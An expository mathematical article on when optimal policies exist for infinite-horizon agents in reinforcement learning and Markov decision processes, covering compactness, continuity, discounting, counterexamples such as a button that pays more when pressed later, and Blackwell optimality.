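# When Optimal Policies Exist in Infinite-Horizon Agent Models

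## Policies, values and what it means for a best one to exist

An infinite-horizon agent model is a mathematical description of an agent that keeps choosing actions forever. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists use such models, and they usually define the ideal agent as one that follows an optimal policy, a rule of behaviour whose expected payoff no other rule exceeds. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, aims to find such a policy. The same definition is used in the theory of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions that do best on average. The definition assumes that an optimal policy exists. When there are infinitely many policies, there may be none, because for each policy there may be another that does slightly better.

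### The model

Time runs in steps t = 1, 2, 3, …. At each step the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and usually a numerical reward rₜ. A history is the finite record so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

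A policy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every history. It is deterministic if it never randomises. An environment gives the probability of the next percept for every history and action, so this probability can depend on the whole past. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Treating the entire history as the state turns any environment into an MDP, but one with infinitely many states.

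A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every finite history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. But the payoff depends on the infinite history, and a single infinite history often has probability zero, as with one particular endless sequence of coin tosses. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea to extend the step-by-step probabilities to a unique probability measure over infinite histories, which can then be used to take averages.

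The value of a policy is the expected utility of the infinite history that results from it. Utility is most often a weighted sum of rewards, γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …, and the most common weights are geometric, meaning that each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Utility can also be any other function of the infinite history, including one that doesn't involve rewards.

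The optimal value is the supremum of the values of all policies, the least number that none of them exceeds. It is a maximum only if some policy has that value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function f(a) = a on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has supremum 1 but no maximum because 1 lies outside the interval. With finitely many policies, the supremum is always a maximum, but an agent that lives forever has infinitely many policies even if it has only two actions. If a policy's value equals the supremum, the supremum is attained and the policy is optimal. A policy whose value is within ε of the supremum is ε-optimal. If the supremum is finite, its definition guarantees that such a policy exists for every ε > 0.

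### A button that pays more later

An optimal policy can fail to exist even with only two actions and no randomness. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent can wait or press at every step. The first press earns a reward of 1 − 1/t if it happens at step t. Everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting.

| First press at step | Value | Shortfall from 1 |
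|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| never | 0 | 1 |

No policy earns more than 1, but a policy can earn arbitrarily close to 1 by pressing late enough, so the supremum is 1. No deterministic policy reaches it, because one that first presses at step t would earn more by waiting until t + 1, and one that never presses earns nothing.

Randomising does not help. Let pₜ be the probability that the first press comes at step t. The value is the sum over all t of pₜ(1 − 1/t). This is an average of numbers below 1, with 0 included for the chance of never pressing, so it is also below 1. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step and presses at the first heads has value 1 − ln 2, about 0.31. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits Dynkin and Yushkevich with the general result that, for total rewards, randomising between policies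 cannot improve on them.

Near-optimal policies, however, are easy to find. Pressing at step t falls short of the supremum by 1/t, so pressing at any step t ≥ 1/ε is ε-optimal.

An agent that knows the optimal value can still fail by trying to protect it one step at a time. Until the agent presses, the optimal value is 1 at every step, because there is always a later step to wait for. Waiting preserves that value, while pressing at step t reduces it to 1 − 1/t. So the agent waits at every step and ends up with 0, the same as if it had pressed at the first step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) contains a theorem that covers this kind of failure, under which a policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing. Roughly, a policy is thrifty if its actions never give up any of the optimal value, and equalizing if it leaves no value forever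 outstanding. Waiting forever is thrifty but not equalizing, whereas pressing at step 100 is equalizing but stops being thrifty when the agent presses.

Wyeth and Hutter trace the problem to a discontinuity in the utility function. As the first press moves from step 10 to step 100 to step 1,000, the history matches endless waiting for longer and its utility climbs towards 1, yet endless waiting itself has utility 0. They therefore allow only continuous utility functions in their general version of AIXI, and show that an optimal policy exists for these functions.

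### Four different questions

The question "Does an optimal policy exist?" often combines several questions, and it is easy to mistake a yes to one for a yes to the next.

The policies first need well-defined, finite values. If rewards are undiscounted, an agent that receives 1 at every step and an agent that receives 1 at every second step both have infinite totals, so the total cannot rank them. Undiscounted rewards that alternate between +1 and −1 have no total. Feinberg and Shwartz note that the expected total is well defined if the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are bounded from above or from below, while a factor of exactly 1 requires further conditions or a different criterion, such as average reward per step. Every policy in the button example has a value between 0 and 1, but finite values do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

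Whether some policy attains the supremum is therefore a separate question. Leike assumes finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and weights with a finite sum. Under those assumptions, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, by a theorem of Tor Lattimore and Hutter. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, also allow weights whose sum is infinite. They warn that an optimal policy then "need not exist without one further assumption", so they also assume that, under every policy, the expected remaining reward tends to zero over time.

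However, the button meets that condition for each policy taken separately. An agent that presses at step 100 earns nothing afterwards, and an agent that never presses earns nothing at all. The condition is useful only if it holds uniformly, meaning that the most any policy could still earn after step t must shrink to zero as t grows. With the button, that maximum stays at 1 however large t gets.

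Having a finite number of states rules out such cases for ordinary discounted rewards, but not for every way of adding up an infinite future. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) constructs an MDP with three states in which the agent chooses, at every odd step, between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at the next step. The paper scores the stream of expected rewards with a kind of average over all time that, like a long-run average, gives each single step weight zero. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. The other half lies entirely on the multiples of 2, but also entirely on the multiples of 4, of 8, and of every higher power of 2.

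The agent should take the early reward nearly always, and the late one just often enough to collect at every multiple of 2ⁿ for some n. That earns 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so a larger n is always better. Never taking the late reward earns only ½. The supremum is 1, and Flesch and colleagues prove that no strategy, randomised or not, attains it. The example depends heavily on its strange average. They also cite a 2023 result of Neyman's that every finite MDP has an optimal policy of the simplest kind if the average respects the time value of money. This means that a stream of rewards never scores lower than another if its running total is never behind.

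The third question is whether a simple policy is good enough, and in the same MDP it is not. A stationary policy, one whose choice depends only on the current state, must take the early reward with the same probability p every time. Its expected reward is then p on odd steps and 1 − p on even ones, which averages to ½ for every p, while policies that count steps can get arbitrarily close to 1. Discounted MDPs with countably many states, by contrast, have a stationary ε-optimal policy for every ε > 0, as Feinberg reports.

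The definition of the state also matters. The button's payoff changes with t, so an MDP description must include the clock in the state, which makes "press at step 100" a stationary policy. An agent that cannot see the clock and may not randomise can only press at once or never, and both are worth 0. If it can instead press with probability 1/100 at each step, its value rises to about 0.95. Randomisation can therefore add a great deal when only simple policies are available, though it adds nothing when all policies are.

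Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs*, studied agents that try to maximise the probability of meeting a goal that depends on which kinds of state recur for ever. With infinitely many states, optimal strategies need not exist, and those that do exist may require infinite memory. A step counter and one extra bit are always enough memory, both for optimal strategies where they exist and for ε-optimal ones.

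An optimal policy can exist even when no computer program can carry it out. Suppose that at step n the environment pays 1 if the agent correctly answers whether the nth computer program ever halts, with geometric discounting. The policy that always gives the right answer is optimal. It is deterministic and depends only on the step number, but Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no program can carry it out. A program that stores the first N answers loses at most a fraction γᴺ of the optimal value, so computable policies can get arbitrarily close to that value but never reach it, much as in the button example. Leike uses the assumptions of finite sets and bounded rewards for existence, and adds the assumption that the discount function is computable for results about computability. AIXI is the best-known agent whose optimal policy exists but is not computable.

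### Optimal from the start, or after every history

A policy can be called optimal if no other policy has a higher value at step 1, before anything has happened. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a stronger definition, in which an optimal policy must attain the optimal value after every history. This includes histories the policy would never produce, such as those that begin with a mistake it does not make.

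The button example shows the difference. The policy "press at step 100 and at no other step" is worth 0.99 at the start. It never produces a history of 100 waits, but if it is placed after one, it waits for ever and earns 0, although the supremum is still 1. The policy "press at every step from 100 onwards" behaves identically when followed from the start and has the same value there, but it is also within 0.01 of the supremum after every history.

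A policy that is exactly optimal from the start can be suboptimal only after histories that it reaches with probability zero. Suppose instead that it falls short of the optimal value by g > 0 after a history that it reaches with probability p > 0, counting rewards at their original weights. Some other policy does better by at least g/2 from that point on. Switching to that policy after this history, and changing nothing else, would raise the value at the start by at least pg/2, which contradicts optimality.

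Leike points out that this argument fails for ε-optimal policies. For example, an environment might lead into a side branch with probability 1/100, and a policy might act optimally everywhere else but forfeit a possible payoff of 1 inside the branch. The policy's value is then within 0.01 of optimal at the start, but 1 below optimal once the agent is in the branch. A policy that is near-optimal at the start can therefore still act badly in rare situations.

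Before speaking of "the" optimal policy, one must also prove that a single policy can be best from every starting state. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), a machine-checked treatment of the theory, handles this step carefully. A policy has one value for each state, and such lists of values are only partially ordered. If one policy earns 1 from state A and 0 from state B, and a second does the reverse, the supremum of the two lists is 1 in both states and neither policy attains it. A policy that remembers its history can solve this problem by checking where the process began and following the policy that is best from there. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a result of this kind for MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, where a single history-dependent policy is optimal from every fixed starting state. It distinguishes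 this from being optimal for every *random* choice of starting state, which is a stronger requirement in that setting.

All this assumes that the agent keeps weighing rewards as it did at the start. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent's plans remain consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at any later time are a constant multiple of the original ones, which holds for geometric discounting. They also describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next, in an environment much like the button's. At the first step, it plans to collect a reward of 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it sees a larger reward one step later and postpones again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never receives a reward, even though each plan is optimal by its weights at the time.

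## Why discounting and finite choices guarantee an optimal policy

With discounting, there is a best time to press the button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. If γ = 0.9, a first press at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t), which rises to about 0.547 at step 4 and then falls. If γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for the best value at about 0.822. Never pressing is still worth 0, but a first press at step 1,000 is now worth almost nothing too, so the value no longer drops suddenly between pressing very late and never pressing.

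The reasoning from the button example also applies to any agent that has finitely many actions and percepts, receives rewards between 0 and some number rₘₐₓ, and measures value as the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … with γ below 1. For such an agent, every environment has an optimal policy. The proof defines what it means for two policies to be close, then shows that the space of policies is compact and that value is continuous on it. A continuous function on a compact space always has a maximum.

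### When two policies are close

Two deterministic policies are close if they take the same actions after every short history. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines the distance between them as e⁻ᵀ, where T is the first step at which they take different actions after some history. Policies that agree for ten steps and differ at the eleventh are e⁻¹¹ apart, or about 0.00002, however much they differ later.

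Randomised policies rarely agree exactly, so it is easier to define convergence for them directly. A sequence of policies converges to a policy π if, after each fixed history, the action probabilities converge to those under π. This is convergence in the product topology, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses for policies that depend on the whole history. For deterministic policies, it is equivalent to convergence in Lattimore and Hutter's distance, because there are only finitely many histories of each length.

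For example, the policies "press only at step n" converge to "never press" as n grows. Each policy presses once, but after any given history, every policy with a large enough n waits.

### Why the space of policies is compact

A policy is a countably infinite list with one entry for each finite history. With two actions and two percepts, an agent can face 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories in its first three decisions, so it has 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic policies for those decisions.

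Each entry in a policy comes from a compact set. For a deterministic policy, this is the finite set of actions. For a randomised policy, it is the set of probability distributions over the actions, which is a line segment if there are two actions and a triangle if there are three. The space of policies is the product of these sets, so it is compact in the product topology by Tychonoff's theorem, which holds for any number of compact spaces.

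A more elementary argument constructs the convergent subsequence directly. We start with any infinite sequence of deterministic policies and number the histories h₁, h₂, h₃, …. Because there are finitely many actions, infinitely many of the policies must take the same action after h₁. We keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of the remaining policies take the same action after h₂, so we keep only those, and we repeat this for every history. The subsequence consists of the first policy kept in round one, a policy kept in round two that comes later in the original sequence, a still later one kept in round three, and so on. For each i, all policies in the subsequence from the ith onwards take the same action after hᵢ. The subsequence therefore converges to the policy that takes this action after each hᵢ.

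The argument is the same for randomised policies, except that in each round we keep policies whose action probabilities converge. This is possible because every bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence.

### Why distant rewards hardly matter

Cut the sum of rewards off after step H. The part cut off is at most rₘₐₓ(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = rₘₐₓγᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rₘₐₓ = 1, this bound shrinks about tenfold every 22 steps:

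| Steps kept (H) | Most that later rewards can add |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 22 | 0.985 |
| 44 | 0.097 |
| 66 | 0.0096 |
| 88 | 0.0009 |

For a tolerance of 0.01, the agent can therefore ignore everything after step 66. Two deterministic policies that agree for the first 66 steps differ in value by at most 0.01 in every environment. The table also gives a crude way to find a 0.01-optimal policy, which is to maximise the expected reward of the first 66 steps and then act arbitrarily.

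For a randomised policy, the expected value of the first H steps is a sum over finitely many histories, each weighted by a product of H action probabilities and H percept probabilities. This truncated value is therefore a polynomial in finitely many of the policy's action probabilities, so it is continuous. The full value differs from it by at most rₘₐₓγᴴ/(1 − γ). Because this bound is the same for every policy and shrinks to zero as H grows, the full value is also continuous. To prove this, if policies πₙ converge to π, we can choose H so that the bound is below ε. For large n, the truncated values of πₙ and π are within ε of each other, so the full values are within 3ε.

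The same argument works for any non-negative weights γ₁, γ₂, … with a finite sum, not only geometric ones. The rewards after step H add at most rₘₐₓ(γ_{H+1} + γ_{H+2} + …), which tends to zero as H grows. Leike and Hutter give the bound for rewards between 0 and 1: two policies that agree for k steps differ in value by at most the share of the total weight that lies after step k. This share can fall slowly. With weights 1/t², it drops below 0.01 after 61 steps but below 0.001 only after 608, compared with 44 and 66 steps for geometric weights with γ = 0.9. The standard definition of discounting in work on universal agents, including *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), still requires a finite sum.

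### From nearly optimal policies to an optimal one

The proof applies the argument of Weierstrass's extreme value theorem to policies. Some sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃, … has values that approach the supremum. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a policy π*. By continuity, the values along that subsequence converge to the value of π*, so π* attains the supremum.

The last step requires only upper semicontinuity, which is weaker than continuity. The value of π* must be at least the limit of the values of the policies converging to it, so an upward jump at the limit is allowed. The undiscounted button example violates this condition because "press at step n" converges to "never press", where the value drops from nearly 1 to 0.

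The theorem so far gives a policy that is optimal from the start, but we want one that is optimal after every history. Let V*(h) be the optimal value from history h onwards, with the next reward at full weight. The agent can choose its later behaviour separately for each percept, so V*(h) is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected value of the next reward plus γ times the optimal value after it. Since there are finitely many actions, a policy can take a maximising action after every history. If it does, then for any H, V*(h) equals the expected discounted reward from the next H steps plus γᴴ times the expected optimal value after them. The second term is at most rₘₐₓγᴴ/(1 − γ), which tends to zero as H grows, so the policy's expected discounted reward from every history h is V*(h). In terms of the thrifty-and-equalizing theorem, discounting makes every thrifty policy equalizing.

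A related test for optimality checks one action at a time. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, credits it to David Blackwell. If payoffs are continuous, a policy is optimal when the agent cannot gain by changing its action after any single history. To see why, suppose another policy did better by 2ε. Copying that policy for a large enough finite number of steps would gain ε, so at least one of those finitely many changes would have to be an improvement by itself.

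Ray also shows how the test fails without continuity. An agent chooses a or b at every step and receives 1 if it chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b earns 0, and changing any single choice to a still earns 0, even though always choosing a would earn 1.

Compactness is most useful for problems that an agent cannot solve one history at a time. For example, an agent that cares only about the current step and the next will postpone a growing reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter ask what such an agent should do if it knows this about itself. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player gains by deviating alone. If rewards stop after a finite number of steps, they can find an equilibrium by working backwards from the last one. They do this for every cut-off, use compactness to extract a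 convergent subsequence of these equilibria, and prove that its limit is an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon problem.

With rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … for stopping at steps 1, 2, 3, …, the postponing agent has exactly two deterministic equilibria. In one, it stops at odd steps, so it collects 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it stops at even steps, so it waits one step and collects 2/3.

Game theorists call the condition on late rewards continuity at infinity. Lecture notes from MIT define an infinite game as continuous at infinity if the largest difference in payoff between strategies that agree up to step T tends to zero as T grows. He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with proving in 1983 that infinite games with finitely many actions have subgame-perfect equilibria under this condition. The decision problem considered here is a game with one player.

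### When the discounts do not sum

Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem also covers weights with an infinite sum, at the price of a condition on the environment. Let σₜ be the largest expected reward, counted at the original weights, that any policy can still have ahead of it at step t:

σₜ = sup over π of Σₕ P(h | π) · V^π(h),

where h runs over the histories of t − 1 steps, P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under π, and V^π(h) is the value of what π collects afterwards. If actions and observations are finite, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and σₜ tends to zero, then an optimal policy exists. The proof is the one above with σₜ in place of the geometric bound, since two policies that agree before step t differ in value by at most σₜ.

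The supremum corrects an earlier version of this condition. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter stated the theorem (their Theorem 8) under Assumption 7, which requires only that the expected remaining reward vanish for each policy separately. The undiscounted button satisfies this assumption, so the assumption is too weak when the weights have no finite sum. The gap is in the proof that value is continuous. At "never press", continuity requires a single bound on the late rewards of all nearby policies, including any that are about to press. The 2011 theorem is correct for weights with a finite sum, because σₜ then tends to zero in every environment.

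Many environments meet the condition even if the weights do not have a finite sum. Suppose nothing is discounted, but at every step the interaction ends with probability at least 1%, whatever the agent does. The chance of reaching step t is at most 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, and the expected number of steps from there is at most 100, so σₜ is at most 100 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹. This limits future rewards just as a discount factor of 0.99 would. Lattimore and Hutter mention the same correspondence as a justification for geometric discounting, which suits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. They also describe a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop discounting and let the environment limit the rewards.

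Without any such limit, weights with an infinite sum do not guarantee an optimal policy, even if they shrink to zero. One example uses the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, with which economists model human impatience, and an environment that gives no reward until the agent first presses a button. After a press at step t, the environment gives a reward of 1 per step until the weighted total is about to pass 1 − 1/t. It then gives one last reward of 1 with the probability that brings the expected total to exactly 1 − 1/t. A press at step 10 yields a reward of 1 at each of steps 11 to 25 and, with probability 0.34, another at step 26, for a value of 0.9. Because the weights have an infinite sum, those remaining after any step are enough to reach the required total. Pressing later is always better, but never pressing yields nothing, so no policy is optimal. The same construction works for any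 weights with an infinite sum. An optimal policy is therefore guaranteed in *every* environment with rewards between 0 and 1 exactly when the weights have a finite sum.

In a single environment, an optimal policy may exist even if σₜ stays large. For example, if an undiscounted agent earns 1 for its first press, whenever that comes, pressing at once is optimal. But σₜ never falls, because an agent that keeps waiting can still earn 1. Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their condition even ε-optimal policies may not exist. This can happen when the supremum is infinite, since no policy with a finite value is then within ε of it.

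### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

The proof also works if the agent's utility is any continuous function of the infinite history. Continuity means that, for any history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps converge to its own utility as n grows. Wyeth and Hutter use this generalization to define their version of AIXI.

The proof needs a single cut-off that works for all histories, like step 66 in the table, and compactness supplies one. Fix a tolerance ε and call a finite history unsettled if two of its infinite continuations differ in utility by more than ε. Every beginning of an unsettled history is also unsettled. Each history has only finitely many possible next steps, so if there were unsettled histories of every length, some infinite history would have only unsettled beginnings. This would contradict continuity at that infinite history. So there is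 a number n such that the first n steps always determine the utility to within ε. The expected utility is then within ε of a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

An optimal policy also exists here if the utility is only upper semicontinuous. The expected value of the highest utility still possible after n steps is continuous in the policy, and it decreases to the true expected utility as n grows. A decreasing limit of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so the expected utility can jump up at a limit of policies but not down.

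This makes goals of avoidance different from goals of achievement. Suppose the utility is 1 if a vase never breaks and 0 if it ever does. Policies that break the vase at step n all have utility 0, but as n grows they converge to a policy that never breaks it, which has utility 1. Because the utility can only jump up in the limit, some policy always maximises the probability of keeping the vase intact forever, provided that there are finitely many actions and percepts and the history records any breakage. Now suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever reaches a target and 0 otherwise. If first pressing a button at step t reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/t, and otherwise puts it permanently out of reach, no policy is optimal.

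### Dropping one premise at a time

Each of these environments breaks one premise and has no optimal policy:

| Premise that fails | Environment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | The agent names a whole number n at step 1 and earns 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n |
| Bounded rewards | γ = 1/2, and a first press at step t earns 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t) | 1 − 1/t |
| Weights with a finite sum | No discounting, and a first press at step t earns 1 − 1/t | 1 − 1/t |

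None of the three premises is necessary. Some problems with infinite action sets have optimal policies under further conditions. Rewards can also grow without limit, provided that the discounted sum of rewards after step n goes to zero uniformly over all policies as n grows. Rewards of up to t at step t meet this condition for any γ below 1, but rewards that double at every step do not meet it for γ = 1/2.

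The number of percepts matters less. If there are countably many, the histories are still countable and Tychonoff's theorem still applies. For each of the finitely many sequences of H actions, nearly all the probability lies on finitely many sequences of percepts, so the truncated value remains continuous. However, the policy space is no longer compact under Lattimore and Hutter's distance. For example, suppose the nth policy in a sequence departs from a common rule only at step 2, and only if the first percept was number n. Any two of these policies are e⁻² apart, so no subsequence converges in that distance, although the sequence converges to the common rule in the product topology.

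A compact policy space does not guarantee an optimal policy if the objective is not continuous. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) describes an MDP with countably many states and finitely many actions, so its stationary policies form a compact space, in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Every deterministic stationary policy earns either 0 or 1 − 1/i for some whole number i, so none reaches the supremum of 1, although a history-dependent policy does.

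Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Ray calls it "effectively the discounting assumption" and shows that it fails in the undiscounted problem of when to eat a cake. In a simple version, eating the whole cake on day n is equally good for every n, but the limit of these plans is never to eat it. Utility drops at the limit, so continuity fails, but eating the cake today is still optimal.

### Why the agent need not randomise

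The policy that takes a maximising action after every history is already deterministic. A second argument turns any optimal randomised policy into a deterministic one, and it covers every utility function with a finite supremum. Suppose the agent randomly draws one action for each possible history before step 1, then follows the resulting table. Histories only grow longer, so the agent meets each one at most once, and drawing actions in advance gives the same probabilities as drawing them on the spot. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a related equivalence, a variant of a theorem by Kuhn, between randomising after each history and choosing a probability distribution over whole trajectories that is compatible with the environment's probabilities.

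The value of a randomised policy is thus an average of the values of deterministic ones. No deterministic policy has a value above the supremum, so the average can equal the supremum only if almost every deterministic policy the agent might draw is optimal. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) also represents randomised policies as probability measures over deterministic ones, for a learning problem with finitely many actions. This makes the objective linear and the set of policies compact.

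The argument requires the agent to see its whole history. An agent that reacts only to its current sensor reading may get the same reading many times, and a single action drawn in advance would force it to respond the same way each time. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) studies such agents. Their discounted value is still continuous on a compact set, so there is a best policy among those that use only the current reading, but it may have to randomise. At each reading, it needs at most as many actions as there are states of the world that could have produced the reading. If every reading identifies the state, that number is one, and the best policy can be deterministic.

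## Rewards that are not discounted

Discounting guarantees an optimal policy because it makes late rewards negligible, but for many goals late events matter as much as early ones. The operator of a power grid may mind an outage in year 30 as much as one in year 1, and a robot that must keep returning to its charger fails if it ever stops. Whether such goals have an optimal policy depends largely on whether the number of states is finite.

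### Totals, averages and tails

The simplest undiscounted score is the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which may be infinite or undefined. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) therefore allows only policies whose total reward is almost surely defined, whether finite or infinite, and has a well-defined expectation. Another solution is to use the limit inferior or limit superior, which always exist. These are roughly the lowest and highest levels to which a sequence keeps returning. If rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, so its limit inferior is 0 and its limit superior is 1.

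The long-run average reward is the limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. The running average may never settle, so this criterion also comes in two versions, one using the limit inferior and the other the limit superior. Suppose an agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. The running average is 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of ones. This stream is therefore worse than a steady 1/2 per step by the limit inferior, but better by the limit superior. If rewards are unbounded, the gap between the two limits can be infinite. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) gives the example of a reward of (−1)ⁿ2ⁿ at step n, for which the running average has limit inferior −∞ and limit superior +∞.

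With random outcomes, it also matters whether one takes the limit or the expectation first. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) considers a process that follows one of two reward streams with equal probability, either 0, 1, 0, 1, … or 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Both streams have limit superior 1, so the expected limit superior is 1. But the expected reward at every step is 1/2, so the limit superior of the expected rewards is 1/2.

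Other goals do not involve amounts of reward. A Büchi objective is to visit a given set of states infinitely often. If we score each step 1 when the agent is in the set and 0 otherwise, the utility of a history is the limit superior of these scores. Their limit inferior is 1 exactly when the agent eventually stays in the set forever.

### Why continuity fails

Long-run averages and Büchi objectives do not depend on any finite initial part of a run. A million initial steps without reward do not lower a long-run average, and an agent can still visit the charger infinitely often after spending that long away from it.

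Such a utility function cannot be continuous unless it is constant. Whatever happens in the first n steps, the history can still continue so that its utility is any of the function's possible values. Two histories that agree for n steps can therefore have any two of these values, however large n is. Even upper semicontinuity fails at every history whose utility is below the supremum, because histories with a higher utility agree with it for arbitrarily many steps. Wyeth and Hutter remark that goals about the infinite tail commonly have no optimal policy, which is why they focus on agents with preferences about events at finite times.

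Discontinuities also appear in very small MDPs. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or move permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. If it moves with probability p at each step, its long-run average reward is 1 for every p > 0 but 0 for p = 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that gradient-based learning can be inefficient because a small change in the policy may change the average reward drastically.

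The expected total reward can be discontinuous at the optimal policy. If staying gives no reward, leaving gives a one-time reward of −1, and a stationary policy leaves with probability p at each step, then the expected total is −1 for every p > 0 and 0 for p = 0, so staying is optimal. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes another finite MDP with such a discontinuity. Both MDPs have optimal policies, so the discontinuity invalidates the compactness proof but does not rule out an optimal policy.

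### The button as discounting disappears

Solving the discounted problem and letting γ tend to 1 does not always solve the undiscounted problem. This method fails for the button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t when first pressed at step t.

With discounting, a first press at step t is worth γᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t). Waiting one more step multiplies the weight by γ and raises the reward from (t − 1)/t to t/(t + 1), so it pays exactly when

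γ · t/(t + 1) > (t − 1)/t.

Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) gives γt² > t² − 1, which is the same as t²(1 − γ) < 1. The agent should therefore press at the first step where t²(1 − γ) is at least 1, which is 1/√(1 − γ) rounded up. If 1/√(1 − γ) is a whole number, pressing then and pressing one step later are equally good.

| γ | Best step to press | Discounted value | Value of the same policy without discounting |
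|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.547 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.822 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.939 | 0.969 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

As γ tends to 1, the optimal value tends to 1. For γ near 1, it falls short by about 2√(1 − γ), half from discounting and half from pressing at a finite step. But the best step at which to press tends to infinity, so the optimal policies converge to never pressing, which is the worst policy available because it earns 0 for every γ.

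The individual policies in the table are still useful. An agent that solves the problem for γ = 0.9999 and presses at step 100 is within 0.01 of the undiscounted supremum. But no choice of γ is best, because a larger one always gives a better policy. What an agent should do when it can improve on every policy is partly a philosophical question.

No policy here remains optimal as γ approaches 1. For example, pressing at step 10 is optimal only if γ is between 1 − 1/81 (about 0.988) and 0.99. Each later step has its own, narrower range of discount factors, and these ranges approach 1 as the step number increases.

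### Why finite MDPs are safe

This crowding cannot happen in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. It can be deterministic and stationary, and it also maximises the long-run average reward.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof, which counts the discount factors at which the ranking of policies changes. Under a stationary policy, the values from each starting state form a vector v that satisfies v = r + γPv, where r contains the expected rewards, P the transition probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so the values are equal either for every discount factor or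 for only finitely many.

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies and starting states, so there are finitely many crossings, and one is the last before γ = 1. Beyond it, the ranking of these policies no longer changes. For each γ, one of these policies is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history. So if one of them is optimal for some γ beyond the last crossing, it is optimal for every other γ beyond it. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also points out that the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy.

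For example, suppose an agent must choose between a single reward of 5 now and a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards. The single reward is worth 5, and the repeated reward is worth γ/(1 − γ). The repeated reward is worth more whenever γ is above 5/6, so choosing it is Blackwell optimal.

With a single reward of R instead of 5, the crossing moves to R/(R + 1), which can be as close to 1 as we like. No discount factor is therefore large enough for all finite MDPs, even those with only a few states. Even when the rewards are bounded, the crossing can be close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the last crossing is of the order of 2^(n/3), so it roughly doubles with every three states added. This matters because standard algorithms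 take longer to run as 1/(1 − γ) grows.

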